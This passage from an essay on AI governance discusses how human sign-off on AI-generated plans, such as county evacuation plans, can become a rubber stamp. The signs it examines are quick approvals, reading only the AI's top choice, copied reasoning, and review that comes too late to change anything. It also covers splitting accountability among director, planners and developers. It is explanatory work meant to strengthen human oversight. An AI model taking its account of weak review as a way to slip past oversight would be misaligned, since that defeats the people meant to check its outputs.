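An organisation can follow all these steps on paper and still approve plans without considering the plans themselves. The easiest sign of this to measure is how quickly plans are approved. At 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, a forty-page plan takes 48 minutes to read, so a director who approves one after four minutes can't have read most of it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports from 2024 that officers in an armed conflict spent as little as twenty seconds on an AI's targeting outputs before approving them,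 mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic. Those approvals were for single targets, but an observer could time approvals of plans the same way.

Another sign is that people examine only what the AI ranks highly. The ICO describes a manager who sees job candidates marked green, amber or red. She reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the system alone rejected the red candidates, even though the manager clicked the button. Similarly, a director who studies Plan A and never opens B or C has let the system reject B and C.

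A reviewer who never changes anything may be careless, or the plans may be good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of cases where people agreed with the AI. An auditor could ask the director to name one option the team rejected and one fact that would have changed her mind. If her written reasons match the AI's wording exactly, she probably didn't think of them herself.

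Sometimes the fault lies in how the organisation has arranged the work. *Automated decision making*, a summary of draft ICO guidance by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists what someone reviewing a decision about an individual must be able to do: see the decision while it can still be changed, change it, understand the system and consider the relevant facts. Many planning approvals would fail the first condition. For example, a director who receives the plan after the buses have left can only sign off on what the system decided.

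Even a careful last-minute check isn't enough to justify a plan. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that human overrides become less reliable in a crisis, when information is incomplete and delay does more harm. That is another reason to question the goals, data and options weeks earlier, when the director can still ask the planners for changes.

### If everyone is responsible

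Dividing the duty to give reasons among so many people could let all of them avoid it. The director blames the planners, the planners blame the integrator, and the integrator points to the developer's manual. Residents who want to know why their street came last could spend months going from one office to the next. With a single accountable person, they would at least know whom to ask.

But one person can't know everything that a justification needs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that in research it is too simple to hold the scientist who presses the final button responsible for everything the system does. Developers, integrators, institutions and users each have different knowledge and control. The paper also calls for a clearer division of responsibility when a system has more autonomy and its actions are harder to reverse. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries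 Using Automated Technologies* likewise examines all the earlier decisions that led to the use of a weapon, as well as the "human in the loop". A county that investigated only the director's signature would miss the person who copied the old weight limit.

The county can give residents one person to question and still draw its reasons from many sources. That person is the director, who must either answer or bring in someone who can. If nobody can defend a number, the failure counts against her, because she adopted a plan that depended on it. This rule gives her a strong motive to find the missing reasons before she signs. She isn't to blame for a lie in the developer's test results, but she still has to explain why she trusted them. If the AI plans alone, the authorising body takes her place.

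The objection still partly holds for small organisations. A county with three emergency planners can't appoint a separate integrator, opposing team and umpire, so one person may hold several of these roles. The county could ask a neighbouring county to attack its plan and do the same in return. Even that would be excessive for a minor change to a bus timetable, where a short note of who checked the figures is enough.
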